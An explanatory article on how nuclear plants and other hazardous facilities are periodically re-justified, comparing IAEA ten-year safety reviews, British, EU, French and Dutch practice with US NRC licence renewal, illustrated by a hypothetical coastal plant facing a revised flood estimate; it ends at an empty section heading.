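# Periodic safety reviews and the repeated justification of licensed facilities

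## Why a licence granted once can go out of date

Operators of nuclear power plants, offshore oil platforms and some other dangerous facilities need official permission to run them, and to get it they must show that the facility is safe enough. In many countries they must show this again, often at set intervals, for as long as the facility runs. This duty is called re-justification. Its best-known form is the periodic safety review (PSR) of a nuclear plant, which covers every important aspect of the plant's safety. *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the typical interval as ten years.

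### A coastal plant and its licence

A hypothetical nuclear power plant on a low stretch of coast received its licence early in 1975. In IAEA (2025) terminology, a licence is a form of authorisation, which is written permission from a government body for a person or organisation, the operator, to conduct specified activities. The regulator grants this permission and then oversees the plant, but the operator remains responsible for safety. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group wrote in *A Common Basis for Judging the Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (1995) that the separate duties of designers, suppliers, builders and regulators in no way diminish this responsibility.

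Before the regulator granted the licence, the operator had to decide what hazards the plant might face. Suppose its engineers studied the tide records and estimated that the worst storm they thought probable would cause a flood four metres above normal sea level. They built a five-metre wall and put the emergency generators behind it. The four-metre flood is part of the plant's design basis, the events and loads that a facility must withstand by design. Such figures depend on judgements. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 156 Systematic Evaluation Program*, safety-related structures must withstand the worst probable flood at the site, but an operator that can count on enough warning to shut the plant down may design them for a smaller flood, with roughly 40% to 60% of the flow. If the warning turns out to be shorter than the operator assumed, designing for the smaller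 flood is no longer enough.

The safety case is the structured argument, with its evidence, that the facility is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the sea will not rise above four metres and the wall will hold back five, so the generators will keep the cooling pumps running. The licensing basis (in US law, the "current licensing basis") is the body of rules, commitments and design information on which the licence rests. The safety case is the reason for thinking that complying with the licensing basis is enough, and that reason can fail while the operator continues to comply.

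### How an approval goes stale

Most obviously, the plant changes. Steel pressure vessels, for instance, become brittle as neutrons strike them. At Trawsfynydd in Wales, one of the Magnox stations (Britain's first generation of gas-cooled power reactors), the vessels received more than twice the neutron dose of any other Magnox steel vessel during routine operation. The figure comes from *Report by HM NII on the results of Magnox LTSRs and PSRs*, in which the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then Britain's nuclear regulator, looked back on two rounds of safety reviews. The reactors shut down in February 1991 until the operator could produce a better safety case for the vessels. In July 1993 the operator announced that they would not restart, because keeping adequate margins against brittle failure would cost too much.

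The effects of modifications are harder to see. Over thirty years the coastal plant gets new pumps, rerouted cables and a different control system. Each change may have passed its own check, but nobody has assessed the plant with all of them in place. For this reason, the IAEA's draft revision of its guide describes periodic reviews as a way to assess the cumulative effects of ageing and modifications.

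Knowledge can also change while the plant stays the same. Suppose that in 1995 geologists find layers of sand inland of the plant and conclude that the sea once came in at seven metres. The first premise of the safety case is now in serious doubt, even though the wall is as high as when it was built, every generator starts, and the operator has kept all its commitments. The operator of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant faced a problem of this kind with its tsunami estimates before 2011. Earthquake estimates have also changed. *Briefing on the Status of Near-Term Task Force Recommendation 2* (Satorius, Uhle and Flanders, 2014) describes how the NRC had operators at 63 American sites reassess their earthquake hazard. The designers had used a fixed set of assumptions about the worst earthquake, whereas current rules require operators to calculate how probable shaking of each strength is. Plants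 where the new estimate exceeded the design earthquake needed further evaluation.

Safety standards also rise, even if the plant and the sea behave exactly as the engineers expected. US regulators first developed criteria for protection against tornadoes in 1968, and the design of every American plant licensed after 1972 takes them into account. The NRC worried that older plants might lack adequate protection, especially those its predecessors had reviewed before 1968. The IAEA advisory group expected newer technology and standards to overtake every plant over a design life of 30 to 40 years or more, which is not necessarily a criticism of the plant.

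New rules often follow new findings, but the two affect the safety case differently. The seven-metre flood removes a reason for believing that the plant is safe. A stricter rule for new plants shows only that engineers could now build a safer one, and the old plant may still be safe enough. The advisory group concluded that older plants need not meet every new standard, and in practice could not. It also noted that many older designs have conservative safety margins, which make up for some of the difference.

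### Inspection, investigation and re-justification

The coastal plant has had inspectors on site throughout. In routine compliance checks, they compare the plant with its licensing basis, checking for example that the wall is five metres high and that the operator tested the generators on time. In physical inspections, they look for cracks and corrosion. When something goes wrong, investigators trace the event back to its causes. All of these people could do their jobs perfectly and still miss the risk of a seven-metre flood, because the wall matches the drawings, the concrete is sound and there has been no flood to investigate. Somebody has to go back to the original argument and check whether its premises are still true.

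British practice distinguished routine inspection from periodic safety review early on. The Energy Secretary, Peter Walker, told the UK Parliament that every reactor had to shut down every two years for maintenance and inspection, and could not restart until the inspectorate was satisfied (Hansard, 1986). Operators of Magnox stations also had to carry out a general safety review after 20 years to deal with longer-term issues. World Nuclear News' *Safety reviews complete for Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B* reports that the inspectorate called an adequate periodic review of these two later stations a necessary basis for ten more years of operation but "in no way sufficient", because certain reactor components need careful examination at every inspection.

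The IAEA advisory group combined both questions in one procedure for older plants. Reviewers first carry out a very thorough compliance check against the standards that applied when the plant was first licensed. In the second phase, the review in depth, they compare the plant with current standards and practices and judge how much each shortfall matters.

### Four choices in every regime

A government that wants operators to re-justify their facilities has to decide which standard applies, who must make the case, when a review is due and what happens if the case fails. Countries have made different choices.

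The regulator could hold the coastal plant to the rules of 1975, to today's rules, or to something in between. Britain chose a middle course. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had Magnox operators compare their stations with modern standards, but did not insist that they meet those standards if they could show they were taking all "reasonably practicable" measures to reduce the risk. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, a 1992 paper by Barrell, the head of Britain's offshore safety regulator, explains the phrase. An operator may weigh the risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it, and need not act if these are so disproportionate to the risk that it would be unreasonable to expect it. The plant's age matters too, so a higher sea wall might be reasonably practicable for a plant with 25 years left to run but not for one with two. This flexibility makes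 the test attractive, but it is also a weakness, because two honest engineers can disagree about whether the wall is required.

Barrell placed the burden of argument on the operator, which has to prove that it has taken every reasonably practicable measure. If the operator of the coastal plant cannot show that a seven-metre flood is too unlikely to matter, it has failed to make its case. If the burden were on the regulator, the same uncertainty would favour the operator, because the regulator would have to show that the flood was likely enough to justify a higher wall. The operator knows the plant best but also has the most to lose from an unfavourable answer, so the inspectorate assessed the Magnox operators' reviews itself, meeting the people who had written the safety cases and visiting the sites as well as examining the paperwork.

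A scheduled review is due after a set time, while a triggered review follows an event or new knowledge. If the geologists publish their findings a year after the coastal plant's ten-year review, a schedule alone could leave the question open for nine years. The British arrangements therefore made ten years a maximum. The inspectorate or the operator could choose a shorter interval if some form of ageing needed closer watching or if operating experience or standards had changed significantly. The United States has no comparable ten-year review. The NRC grants a 40-year licence, which it may renew for 20 years at a time, and relies on continuous oversight in between.

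If the argument for continued operation fails, the result may be closure, repairs or a promise of repairs. The IAEA advisory group held that a plant should shut down if it has a critical deficiency that the operator can neither remove nor compensate for. Lesser gaps call for a list of improvements in order of priority, with the plant running in the meantime. A backfit is a change that a regulator requires to an existing facility because of a new or changed requirement. The consequences of a review can be hard to classify. After the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate assessed the Berkeley station in 1988, the station's operator had until March 1989 to produce a satisfactory programme of modifications and complex inspections. It closed the station that month instead. The inspectorate recorded the reasons as economic and unconnected with safety, yet elsewhere in the same report it counted Berkeley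 among the stations that closed because their operators could not justify running them further. Both descriptions are fair, because the review made continued operation more expensive and the operator chose not to pay for the work.

### Origins

In the United States the NRC began its Systematic Evaluation Program in 1977 for plants licensed before November 1975, when it issued the Standard Review Plan, its guide for assessing designs. The coastal plant would have just qualified. Case (1977), in *Systematic Evaluation of Operating Reactors*, told the commissioners that the aim was to find out how far older reactors met current licensing requirements and to reach a balanced position on backfitting them. A group of ten people identified 137 issues on which requirements had changed, and the NRC's staff, rather than the operators, compared ten of the 51 older plants with the 1975 plan. According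 to the NRC's *Final Disposition of the Systematic Evaluation Program Lessons-Learned Issues* (1995), 27 issues needed correction at one or more of the ten. Even so, the NRC's *Forwards summary of significant findings from SEP Phases I & II* (1984) reported that the designs compared well with current criteria. The other 41 plants never had this review, which mattered in 1990, when the staff proposed a rule for renewing licences. The rule rested on the principle that existing licensing bases, ageing aside, already gave adequate protection, and the staff admitted a potential weakness in the case for the 41. They went through the 27 issues one by one, and by 1995 they counted four as resolved, two as minor, 20 as covered by other programmes and one as still awaiting a priority. They required nothing further of operators.

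Britain's reviews began in the late 1970s, when the operators of Magnox stations asked to run them beyond their expected minimum life of 20 to 25 years, a figure the owners had used to appraise the investment. The inspectorate agreed on condition that each operator carried out a long-term safety review to confirm that the plant was adequately safe, identify anything that might limit its safe life, and compare it with modern standards. The reviews of Berkeley and Bradwell found 12 issues that probably affected most of the other stations, and operators gave these priority, at an estimated cost of about £100 million. In 1990 the inspectorate added a duty of periodic review to every nuclear site licence. A 1991 IAEA conference called for a common basis for judging older plants, and the IAEA issued a safety guide on periodic review in 1994 and its advisory group's report a year later. Offshore,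 reform followed the Piper Alpha platform disaster of July 1988 and Lord Cullen's public inquiry. Operators would have to write a safety case for every installation and get the regulator to accept it, and Barrell was clear that preparing one would "not be a one-off exercise".

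## The ten-year periodic safety review of nuclear power plants

The IAEA's current guide, SSG-25, sets out in detail how an operator should review a nuclear plant. It dates from 2013, replaced a 2003 edition, and contains only recommendations. It supports the agency's safety requirements for operating plants, under which operators must assess their plants systematically throughout the plants' lives and take account of operating experience and significant new safety information. The agency considers routine and special reviews too narrow to meet that requirement, and describes the periodic review of the whole plant as common international practice. The requirements themselves generally bind an operator only once a government has written them into national law.

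The IAEA is revising its 2013 guide to periodic safety review. Member states received the draft, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants* (DS535), for comment. In March 2026 the IAEA listed it at step 9, at which the drafters deal with those comments. The draft must still pass a second committee review and be endorsed by the agency's Commission on Safety Standards before publication at step 14. In June 2026 a commercial catalogue still listed the 2013 guide as the current edition, so the agency does not seem to have published the revision, and the 2013 guide still applies. The draft keeps the guide's structure and most of its text, but it separates breaches of the licence from shortfalls against newer standards, which the 2013 guide treats together.

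### What the operator has to establish

Suppose the coastal plant started up in 1975 and its third review is due in 2005. The IAEA gives a review four objectives. The operator must determine whether its equipment and operating arrangements are good enough to keep the plant safe until the next review in 2015, or until closure if that comes sooner. It must also determine how far the plant conforms to current standards and operating practices, and how much of its safety documentation, including the licensing basis, remains valid. Finally, it must identify the changes the plant needs and set dates for them.

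The first objective concerns the plant's future condition, which distinguishes a review from an audit. For example, a pump that works in 2005 but will probably wear out by 2010 counts as a problem in the 2005 review. The last objective covers outdated assumptions, such as the four-metre flood assumed for the coastal plant.

### From the basis document to the agreed plan

The IAEA divides the review into four phases, which may overlap. In the preparation phase, the operator writes a basis document and the regulator agrees to it. The document sets the scope, method and milestones of the review, the standards against which reviewers will compare the plant, and which standard prevails when two conflict. If a country lacks adequate national standards, the operator uses international ones. Either way, the standards of the country that designed the reactor deserve special consideration. The operator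 and regulator also agree in advance on how to rank findings, which makes it harder for either to adjust the criteria to suit the results.

The basis document also sets the cut-off date, after which new standards and information are left out of the review. Several teams work in parallel, and without a common date one might assess the sea defences against a new flood estimate while another assessed the generators against the old one. A cut-off can, however, delay the use of new findings.

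In the second phase the operator carries out the review. The first review of an old plant may show that the drawings do not match the plant, or that nobody has a complete record of what the designers meant a component to withstand. The operator then has to reconstruct the design basis before anyone can judge whether it is still adequate. Later reviews usually take much less effort because reviewers can concentrate on what has changed. The IAEA still asks reviewers to consider explicitly whether the previous review remains valid, so that they do not accept its mistakes as fact.

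The operator's staff need not do all of this themselves. The IAEA suggests that outside specialists may be better at reviewing safety culture and human factors, where managers would otherwise be judging their own organisation. The operator remains fully responsible even if it hires them. It reports the results, good and bad, and proposes an integrated implementation plan, which is a single schedule of changes in order of priority.

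In the third phase, the regulator's staff examine the reports, raise further issues, and decide whether the licensing basis remains valid. They may repeat important calculations with different computer codes, which can expose an error that a reader of the operator's report would miss. In the fourth phase, the operator and regulator agree on the implementation plan and its timetable, and the review ends.

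The review ends with a plan for improvements. The IAEA does not count the building work as part of the review, so an operator can finish the 2005 review on time before building the higher sea wall it planned. To limit the delay, the draft recommends that operators complete most improvements "far in advance" of the next review, tell the regulator about significant delays, and take adequate interim measures where a change will take a long time. It also recommends that the operator publish a summary of the review.

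Both versions of the guide limit the whole process to three years, and normally less after the first review. For the coastal plant, that means starting by 2002. If the next review must end in 2015 and also takes three years, it will start in 2012, leaving seven years for construction between reviews. An operator that needs eight years for a major change will still be working on the old plan when the next review starts.

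### Fourteen safety factors

The IAEA divides the review of an entire plant into 14 safety factors in five groups to make it manageable. The factor names below come from the draft, and the examples show how the factors apply to the coastal plant.

| Group | Safety factors | A question for the coastal plant |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | Plant design; actual condition of structures, systems and components; equipment qualification; ageing | Do the pumps added since 1975 overload the emergency power supply? |
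| Safety analysis | Deterministic safety analysis; probabilistic safety assessment; hazard analysis | How high a flood should the plant now expect? |
| Performance and feedback of experience | Safety performance; feedback of operating experience | Did the operator change anything after a flood at another plant? |
| Management | Organisation, management system and safety culture; operational limits and conditions and operating procedures; human factors; emergency planning | Could the night shift connect a spare pump in time? |
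| The environment | Radiological impact on the environment | Do fish near the outfall contain more radioactivity than before the plant opened? |

Equipment qualification is the evidence that a component will work in the conditions under which the plant would need it, such as the heat and steam of an accident. In deterministic safety analysis, engineers assume a particular failure and calculate whether the plant copes with it. In probabilistic safety assessment, they estimate how often combinations of failures would lead to damage. The two methods can rank the same weakness differently, since a deterministic analysis may show that the plant cannot survive an event whose estimated frequency in the probabilistic assessment is once in a million years.

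Reviewers normally check the plant's design against current requirements clause by clause. They also have to assess the combined effect of modifications. The IAEA gives the examples of the load on electrical supplies and the demand for cooling water after a reactor shuts down, either of which can grow beyond what the designers provided for. To assess the condition of equipment, reviewers use maintenance records and test results, and where data are missing they walk through the plant or carry out special tests. The review of safety culture can include interviews with staff at every level, in which case the IAEA wants behavioural scientists on the team.

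Reviewers would consider the seven-metre flood under hazard analysis. Under the draft, they are asked to consider how hazards may change before the next review, and climate change is mentioned explicitly. Under plant design, they are also asked to confirm that there are enough margins to avoid cliff-edge effects, in which a small increase in a load makes the consequences abruptly worse. With a sea wall, for example, the coastal plant's generators are dry at 4.9 metres of water but may all be under water at 5.1 metres. An error of a few centimetres in the estimate of the worst flood matters far more at that point than it would at three metres.

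The draft also widens the scope of the review. The 2013 guide generally left out physical security because of its confidentiality, but under the draft reviewers should look at places where security and safety interfere with each other, such as a security procedure that delays staff on their way to emergency equipment. The draft also adds accidents that affect every reactor on a site at once to the review of emergency planning, so reviewers have to check whether a crew and a set of pumps sufficient for one reactor are enough for all of them.

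The IAEA does not insist on this division, provided that the operator covers everything by some other means. Any division has a drawback, however, because a real problem rarely belongs to one factor. The seven-metre flood is a matter for hazard analysis, the low position of the generators for plant design, and the spare pump for emergency planning and human factors. Each team could report a tolerable weakness in its own area without anyone noticing that all of these weaknesses could be part of the same accident.

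### Breaches and shortfalls

Reviewers record strengths, where the plant matches good current practice, and deviations, where it falls short. The draft divides remedies for deviations into corrective actions, for plants that do not comply with their current licensing basis, and safety improvements, for plants that comply with it but not with current standards or practice. In the 2013 guide, "safety improvements" covers both.

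Suppose surveyors find that the coastal plant's wall has sunk to 4.7 metres, although the licensing basis requires five. The operator must take corrective action, and under the draft it should do so immediately, without waiting for the review to finish. Now suppose that the wall is still five metres high, but new plants must keep their emergency generators in separate buildings and the coastal plant has all of its generators in one. The operator is not in breach, but it should separate them if that is reasonably practicable.

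The draft attaches the words "reasonably practicable" only to safety improvements. An operator can therefore argue that bringing an old plant up to a new standard would cost too much, but it cannot argue in the same way against keeping its existing commitments.

The seven-metre flood does not fit neatly into either class. The plant complies with its licensing basis, so a higher wall counts as a safety improvement and the operator may weigh its cost, even though the finding undermines the safety case itself. The IAEA sets out three responses to such a finding. If the operator foresees circumstances that could affect safe operation, it should take appropriate action to keep the licensing basis valid. If a finding poses an immediate and significant risk, the operator should take prompt corrective action. If an unacceptable risk makes a modification necessary, the operator should halt the relevant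 operations until the modification or an adequate interim measure is in place. All three depend on someone concluding that the danger is real. While experts still disagree about the sand layers, the operator can treat the flood as one more possible improvement and cite the cost of the wall as a reason not to build it.

Some deviations have no practicable remedy. An operator cannot easily move a reactor to higher ground or thicken a containment building, the structure that would hold in radioactive material after an accident. In such a case the IAEA expects the operator to do the following:

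1. document why no reasonable and practicable improvement exists;
2. assess the risk that remains and justify continued operation despite it, including operation in the long term;
3. seek the regulator's agreement, as national rules require;
4. return to the issue after an appropriate period to see whether a practicable solution has appeared.

An operator that knows of a possible improvement but considers it unnecessary only has to record its reasons and close the matter. An operator that finds "nothing practicable" is expected to return to the issue after some years, which is the main burden of that finding. The 2013 guide weakens this expectation in its chapter on the global assessment, which recommends that operators pursue improvements judged impracticable no further. The corresponding chapter of the draft does not repeat that advice.

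Because practicability depends partly on a plant's remaining life, the draft asks the operator to consider how long a change will be useful as well as how much safety it adds. If the coastal plant finishes its review in 2005, completes a new wall in 2009 and closes in 2015, the wall protects it for six years. If the plant closes in 2035, the same wall protects it for 26 years at the same price. An operator could honestly reject the wall because it expects to close the plant in 2015, then extend the plant's life a few years later. Unless someone reopens the decision on the wall, the plant could run for decades without a wall that would have been worth building.

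### The global assessment

Once the reviews of the individual safety factors are complete, the operator combines them in a global assessment to judge whether the plant is fit to continue operating. An interdisciplinary team carries out this assessment. Some members come from the review teams, and others must be independent of them, since people who have spent two years on one factor may defend their own conclusions.

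The team first looks for deviations that are acceptable individually but may not be acceptable together. Several related deviations can also point to a fault in the organisation that no single review found. At the coastal plant, a late generator test, an out-of-date emergency procedure and a backlog of pump repairs may each be trivial, but together they suggest that the maintenance department is understaffed.

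The IAEA also allows the team to set a strength against a weakness, temporarily or permanently. In its example, a plant lacks automatic protection against a slow reactor fault of very low probability, and trained staff with good procedures compensate by acting themselves. The staff have time to act because the fault is slow, and the plant will seldom rely on them because the fault is very improbable. A crew that has to carry pumps through a flooded yard within an hour has neither advantage. The IAEA's review of human factors should test whether such actions are feasible, and confidence in the compensation depends on the quality of that test.

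Probabilistic estimates help the team compare options and set priorities, but under both versions of the guide a decision cannot rest on numbers alone, which limits what an operator can do with a favourable calculation. The result is also harder for an outsider to check, because experts make the final judgement on how 14 sets of findings fit together.

The draft says the team should also check defence in depth, the principle that several independent barriers stand between a fault and the public, so that no single failure leads to harm. The team should also check how far the plant has practically eliminated sequences of events that could cause a large radioactive release, or one too early for people nearby to be protected. According to the IAEA's *DS535 RC members comments Resolution Table* (2025), South Korea's representatives wanted the draft to go further and treat the global assessment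 as a documented safety case for long-term operation, with a structured logic and an explicit treatment of uncertainties. The drafters replied that the guide should give only the main points and leave countries free to develop equally effective approaches. A global assessment can therefore meet the IAEA's recommendations without presenting its reasoning as a structured argument.

The assessment ends with a two-part justification for continued operation. The first part covers the time before the operator has made the agreed changes. For example, if a plant needs a higher wall by 2009, this part explains why it is safe enough to run in 2006. The second part covers the longer term, if some shortfalls will remain permanently.

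### Why ten years

The IAEA recommends the first review about ten years after a plant starts up and further reviews every ten years until it closes. In 2013 it listed eight kinds of change that are likely within ten years, including ageing, accumulated modifications, new standards and knowledge, growing operating experience, and changes in how the plant runs, its surroundings, its staff and its management structure. The draft adds lessons from major events at other nuclear or industrial facilities, and changes in hazards or new information about them.

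These reasons show that a plant's safety case needs a fresh look after a decade, but not that ten years is better than eight or twelve. The 2013 guide calls the interval reasonable "on the basis of international experience". The reasons against a longer interval are more specific. Important problems could stay hidden for longer, and the people who carried out the last review may have left, so an operator that reviews its plant every 20 years would have to learn how to do it each time.

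The phrase "every ten years" is a little imprecise. China asked the IAEA to specify that operators should finish the review at the ten-year point. The drafters kept the old wording because countries define the length of a review differently, and in some an operator can finish its review before the regulator has accepted it. Because a review may take three years, two countries can both follow the guide while one reaches a conclusion years before the other.

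The timing of reviews is harder to set for small modular reactors, because a plant might consist of several identical modules that started up years apart, and some designs refuel very rarely or replace a whole module at a time. The IAEA recommends that the interval between reviews should not depend on refuelling cycles, and that operators should preferably review identical modules on a site together, even though some will then have their first review early. Replacing a reactor module does not renew the site, the management or the sea wall.

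The IAEA accepts that some countries prefer not to hold ten-year reviews. Their regulators instead run continuous programmes to deal with particular safety problems, significant events and new standards as they arise. The best-known case is the United States, which declined to adopt the ten-year model. According to the IAEA's guide, such programmes can achieve the same results if they have the right scope, frequency, depth and rigour, and they spare the operator from making many changes at once. Regulators can also act on a new flood estimate in the year it appears.

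An alternative programme should still meet the same four objectives. It is difficult to establish how far the whole plant conforms to current standards by taking up one issue at a time, because nobody has to look at matters that have not yet become issues. A continuous programme would need some equivalent of the global assessment, or good evidence that it had missed nothing important. The IAEA offers countries that run periodic reviews a peer-review service that compares their review programmes with IAEA standards.

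### Binding duties in Europe and Britain

The European Union's 2009 nuclear safety directive, as amended by Directive 2014/87/Euratom, requires member states to ensure that licence holders systematically reassess the safety of their installations at least every ten years, under the regulator's control. The reassessment must confirm that the plant complies with its current design basis and identify further improvements, taking account of ageing, operating experience, recent research and developments in international standards. The directive has no equivalent of the 14 safety factors, so national regulators decide how to organise the work.

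The amended directive also requires licence holders to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to limit its consequences and avoid early or large radioactive releases. This objective applies in full to installations that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older plants it serves as a reference for the timely introduction of reasonably practicable improvements, including those identified in periodic reviews. The operator of a plant from 1975 therefore has to compare it with the objective for new plants and explain the difference, but does not have to bring it up to the level of a new plant.

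British law is shorter and leaves more to the regulator. Under Licence Condition 15, which is attached to every nuclear site licence, the licensee must have adequate arrangements for reviewing and reassessing its safety cases systematically and at intervals, and must carry them out. The ten-year interval comes from the regulator's guidance and each operator's arrangements under the condition, not from the condition itself. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the inspectorate's successor, can direct a licensee to carry out a review and can specify its timing and subject. Breaking a licence condition is a criminal offence.

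A law that sets a fixed maximum interval between reviews lets the regulator show from the calendar that an operator is late, but operators may come to treat the maximum as the normal interval. The British wording lets the regulator demand an earlier review, but depends more on the regulator's willingness to do so.

### The French fourth review

French law requires a review of every reactor every ten years. The review has two parts, which resemble the draft's two classes of remedy. The operator, EDF, checks whether the reactor complies with the rules that apply to it, and then reassesses its safety in light of newer knowledge and practice. Because EDF's reactors come in series of nearly identical units, EDF and the regulator settle the questions common to a whole series in a generic phase before the reviews of individual reactors.

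The fourth review of the 900 MW series, the oldest reactors in the French fleet, covered 32 units and dealt with their operation beyond 40 years, the life their designers had assumed for some of the equipment. The regulator at the time, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), had EDF use the safety objectives for third-generation reactors as its reference. These included the EPR, which EDF was then building at Flamanville. A reactor designed in the 1970s cannot be turned into an EPR, so the review had to consider how close EDF could reasonably bring the older units to those objectives.

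EDF was to meet a safety objective for core meltdowns in its 900 MW reactors similar to the EPR's, but by other means, because it could not practicably install the EPR's own solution. An EPR has a special compartment where molten fuel would spread out and cool before it could penetrate the concrete base. The 900 MW reactors have no such compartment, so EDF proposed to let the molten fuel spread over the floor below and beside the reactor vessel and then flood it with water. A new cooling system would carry heat out of the containment building, so that operators would not have to release gas from it to keep the pressure down. Other changes strengthened the cooling of spent fuel and the protection against extreme earthquakes and floods.

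In February 2021 ASN concluded that EDF's programme, together with further measures that ASN imposed, would allow the reactors to run for ten more years after their fourth review. The decision covered the whole series, but each reactor still needed its own review, in a sequence due to run until 2031. EDF was to make many of the changes during the long outages that accompany the reviews, and others some years later. The first reactor in the sequence, Tricastin 1, had its outage in 2019, before ASN reached its conclusion on the series. ASN also required EDF to report every year on its progress and on whether it and its contractors had the industrial capacity to keep to the timetable.

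The cost of a review is hard to isolate. In 2020 EDF estimated that its refurbishment programme, the Grand Carénage, would cost €49.4 billion between 2014 and 2025, but that figure covers the entire fleet and combines heavy maintenance with safety work. The timetable matters as much as the list of changes, since the same engineers and suppliers have to serve dozens of reactors.

Reviewing a series of reactors together avoids much repeated analysis, and modifying a lead unit first lets EDF learn before it modifies the rest. However, an error in the generic phase affects 32 reactors at once. The IAEA therefore recommends generic reviews only for matters that are alike across the reactors, and separate reviews for matters such as the site and the condition of the equipment.

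Twenty of the 1300 MW reactors have reached or will soon reach 40 years of operation, according to *LTE French 1300 MWe reactor fleet* (2025), an expert report from Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. In July 2025 the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection, which had replaced ASN that January, took the corresponding generic decision for this series and set the conditions for operation beyond the fourth review. Each reactor still needs its own review, as with the 900 MW series.

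### Borssele and a longer horizon

The French decisions cover ten years. The task grows when an operator wants approval for longer, as at the Dutch plant at Borssele. The plant's first period of long-term operation runs from the start of 2014 to the end of 2033, and the proposed second period would run from 2034 to the end of 2053. A special periodic safety review is meant to support the case for the second period and identify possible improvements.

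When an operator uses a review to support a longer operating life, the IAEA recommends that the review consider the entire planned period. At Borssele that means predicting the state of the plant in 2053, including large parts that the operator cannot easily replace, such as the reactor vessel. The planning also covers non-physical ageing, in which knowledge, standards or documents go out of date while the equipment remains sound. Reviewers compare the plant with each clause of the chosen standards, some of which are requirements and others only guidelines or examples of good practice. Safety improvements and the measures that are mandatory for the longer life have separate implementation plans.

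A forecast over 20 years will contain more errors than one over ten, and an ageing programme cannot compensate for some of them, such as a wrong prediction of what will be known about floods in 2045. The IAEA therefore recommends that periodic reviews continue after the regulator approves long-term operation, every ten years or as often as the regulator requires. On a ten-year cycle, Borssele's operator would have to justify again, around the middle of the period, its case for running until 2053, taking into account ten years of new evidence.

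## Licence renewal in the United States: old rules or current standards

An American nuclear plant has a scheduled review only when its operator applies to renew the licence. The NRC then examines how the plant is ageing but does not compare it with the standards a new plant would have to meet. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, two reactors that entered commercial operation in 1970 and 1973 may now run until 2050 and 2053, according to Eurasia Review's *Point Beach Units Cleared For 80 Years Of Operation*. This was their second renewal, which about 13 American reactors had received by then.

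The commissioners who head the NRC considered holding old plants to current standards but decided against it, and they gave detailed reasons.

### The 1991 rule

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 limits most operating licences to 40 years but permits renewal. By the late 1980s the oldest licences were close to expiring, and nobody had settled what an operator would have to show to renew one. Operators wanted an answer early because they expected to need 10 to 15 years to plan and build a replacement power station. In 1988 the NRC's staff put three options to the public. An old plant could keep its existing licensing basis, keep it and undergo extra reviews in the areas most important to safety, or meet the standards for new plants at the time of its application.

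The commissioners kept the old rules and added a review of ageing. The NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal* (1991) introduced the renewal rule, Part 54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and explained the reasoning.

A plant renews its licence under its current licensing basis, which includes the regulations that apply to the plant, the NRC's orders, the licence conditions, any exemptions, the latest safety analysis report and the operator's written commitments. The NRC adds to this basis over the years, and the operator may change parts of it within limits. A plant licensed in 1975 therefore renews under the rules of 1975 plus any requirements the NRC has since applied to it, but not those imposed only on newer plants.

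The commissioners first proposed to write into the regulations a general finding that existing plants still had adequate protection. They dropped that finding from the final rule and relied instead on a more modest claim, that the NRC's normal processes were broad and rigorous enough to make a fresh review unnecessary.

### The 1995 revision and the ageing review

The 1991 rule required applicants to look for ageing "unique to license renewal", and they struggled to find any, since steel, for example, corrodes in the same way before and after a licence expires. By 1995 the NRC accepted that nobody had identified a form of ageing that would begin only after year 40. Its *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995) deleted the phrase and introduced a simpler procedure, which still applies.

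The applicant first lists the equipment that performs a safety function and any other equipment whose failure could prevent that function. It also lists the equipment it relies on to comply with five particular regulations, such as those on fire and on the loss of all alternating-current power. The applicant need not consider hypothetical chains of failure that lie outside the licensing basis and have never happened.

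The operator then removes from the list the parts that work by moving or changing state, such as pumps, and the parts that it replaces on a fixed schedule. The passive, long-lived parts remain, including the reactor vessel, the pipes and the containment building. The rule divides parts this way because tests usually reveal when a pump is worn. Another NRC regulation, the maintenance rule, also requires operators to monitor such equipment or maintain it well enough to make monitoring unnecessary, and to evaluate the results at least every 24 months. Operators may do little maintenance on a pipe or a wall because they regard it as inherently reliable.

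For each part still on the list, the applicant must show that it will manage the effects of ageing well enough for the part to do its job until the renewed licence ends. It does not have to identify every physical mechanism. The commissioners feared that such a search could turn into "an open-ended research project". Officials from Illinois objected that an operator cannot manage an effect without some understanding of its cause. The commissioners agreed that effects and causes cannot be wholly separated, but they wanted operators to detect the loss of function first and then look for the cause.

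The applicant must also address time-limited ageing analyses, which are calculations that assumed a 40-year life. An engineer in 1975 may have worked out how much neutron radiation the reactor vessel would absorb by 2015, or how many times a pipe would heat up and cool down. The applicant must show that the old result still covers the longer period, extend the calculation, or manage the ageing concerned.

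Suppose the coastal plant were in the United States, with a licence due to expire in 2015. Its sea wall is passive and long-lived, so the operator would have to show how it would detect cracks and settlement up to 2035. The ageing review would mostly exclude the emergency generators because they are active equipment. It would also exclude the new estimate of a seven-metre flood, because the higher estimate is unrelated to the wall's ageing.

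### What the NRC has to find

Section 54.29, *Standards for issuance of a renewed license* (eCFR, as it stood in July 2026), lists the conditions for a renewed licence. The operator must have identified the actions needed to deal with ageing and the time-limited analyses, and must have taken them or be going to take them. These actions must give "reasonable assurance" that operation will continue in accordance with the current licensing basis. The NRC must also have met its environmental review requirements and dealt with any request in the proceedings to waive one of its regulations.

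The NRC therefore judges a plant against its own licensing basis. To renew the coastal plant's licence, it would have to find that the wall will continue to meet the licence's requirements, but it would not have to decide whether those requirements are strict enough.

The NRC does not have to find that the plant complies with its licensing basis on the day of renewal, because the commissioners judged that inspections and the operator's own checks already gave enough assurance. Since 1995 the rule has distinguished problems that belong to the renewal from problems that the operator must solve under its existing licence. At the public hearing, opponents may challenge the operator's plans for ageing and its compliance with the environmental rules, but they cannot normally argue that the flood estimate is out of date.

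By contrast, the IAEA's objectives for a periodic review include finding out how far the plant conforms to current standards. The commissioners justified leaving this out of renewal reviews by arguing that continuous oversight keeps each plant's licensing basis adequate and that ageing is, with possible minor exceptions, the only new safety issue that arises at renewal. They concluded that a renewal review need not reopen anything else.

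### Does continuous oversight keep the licensing basis adequate?

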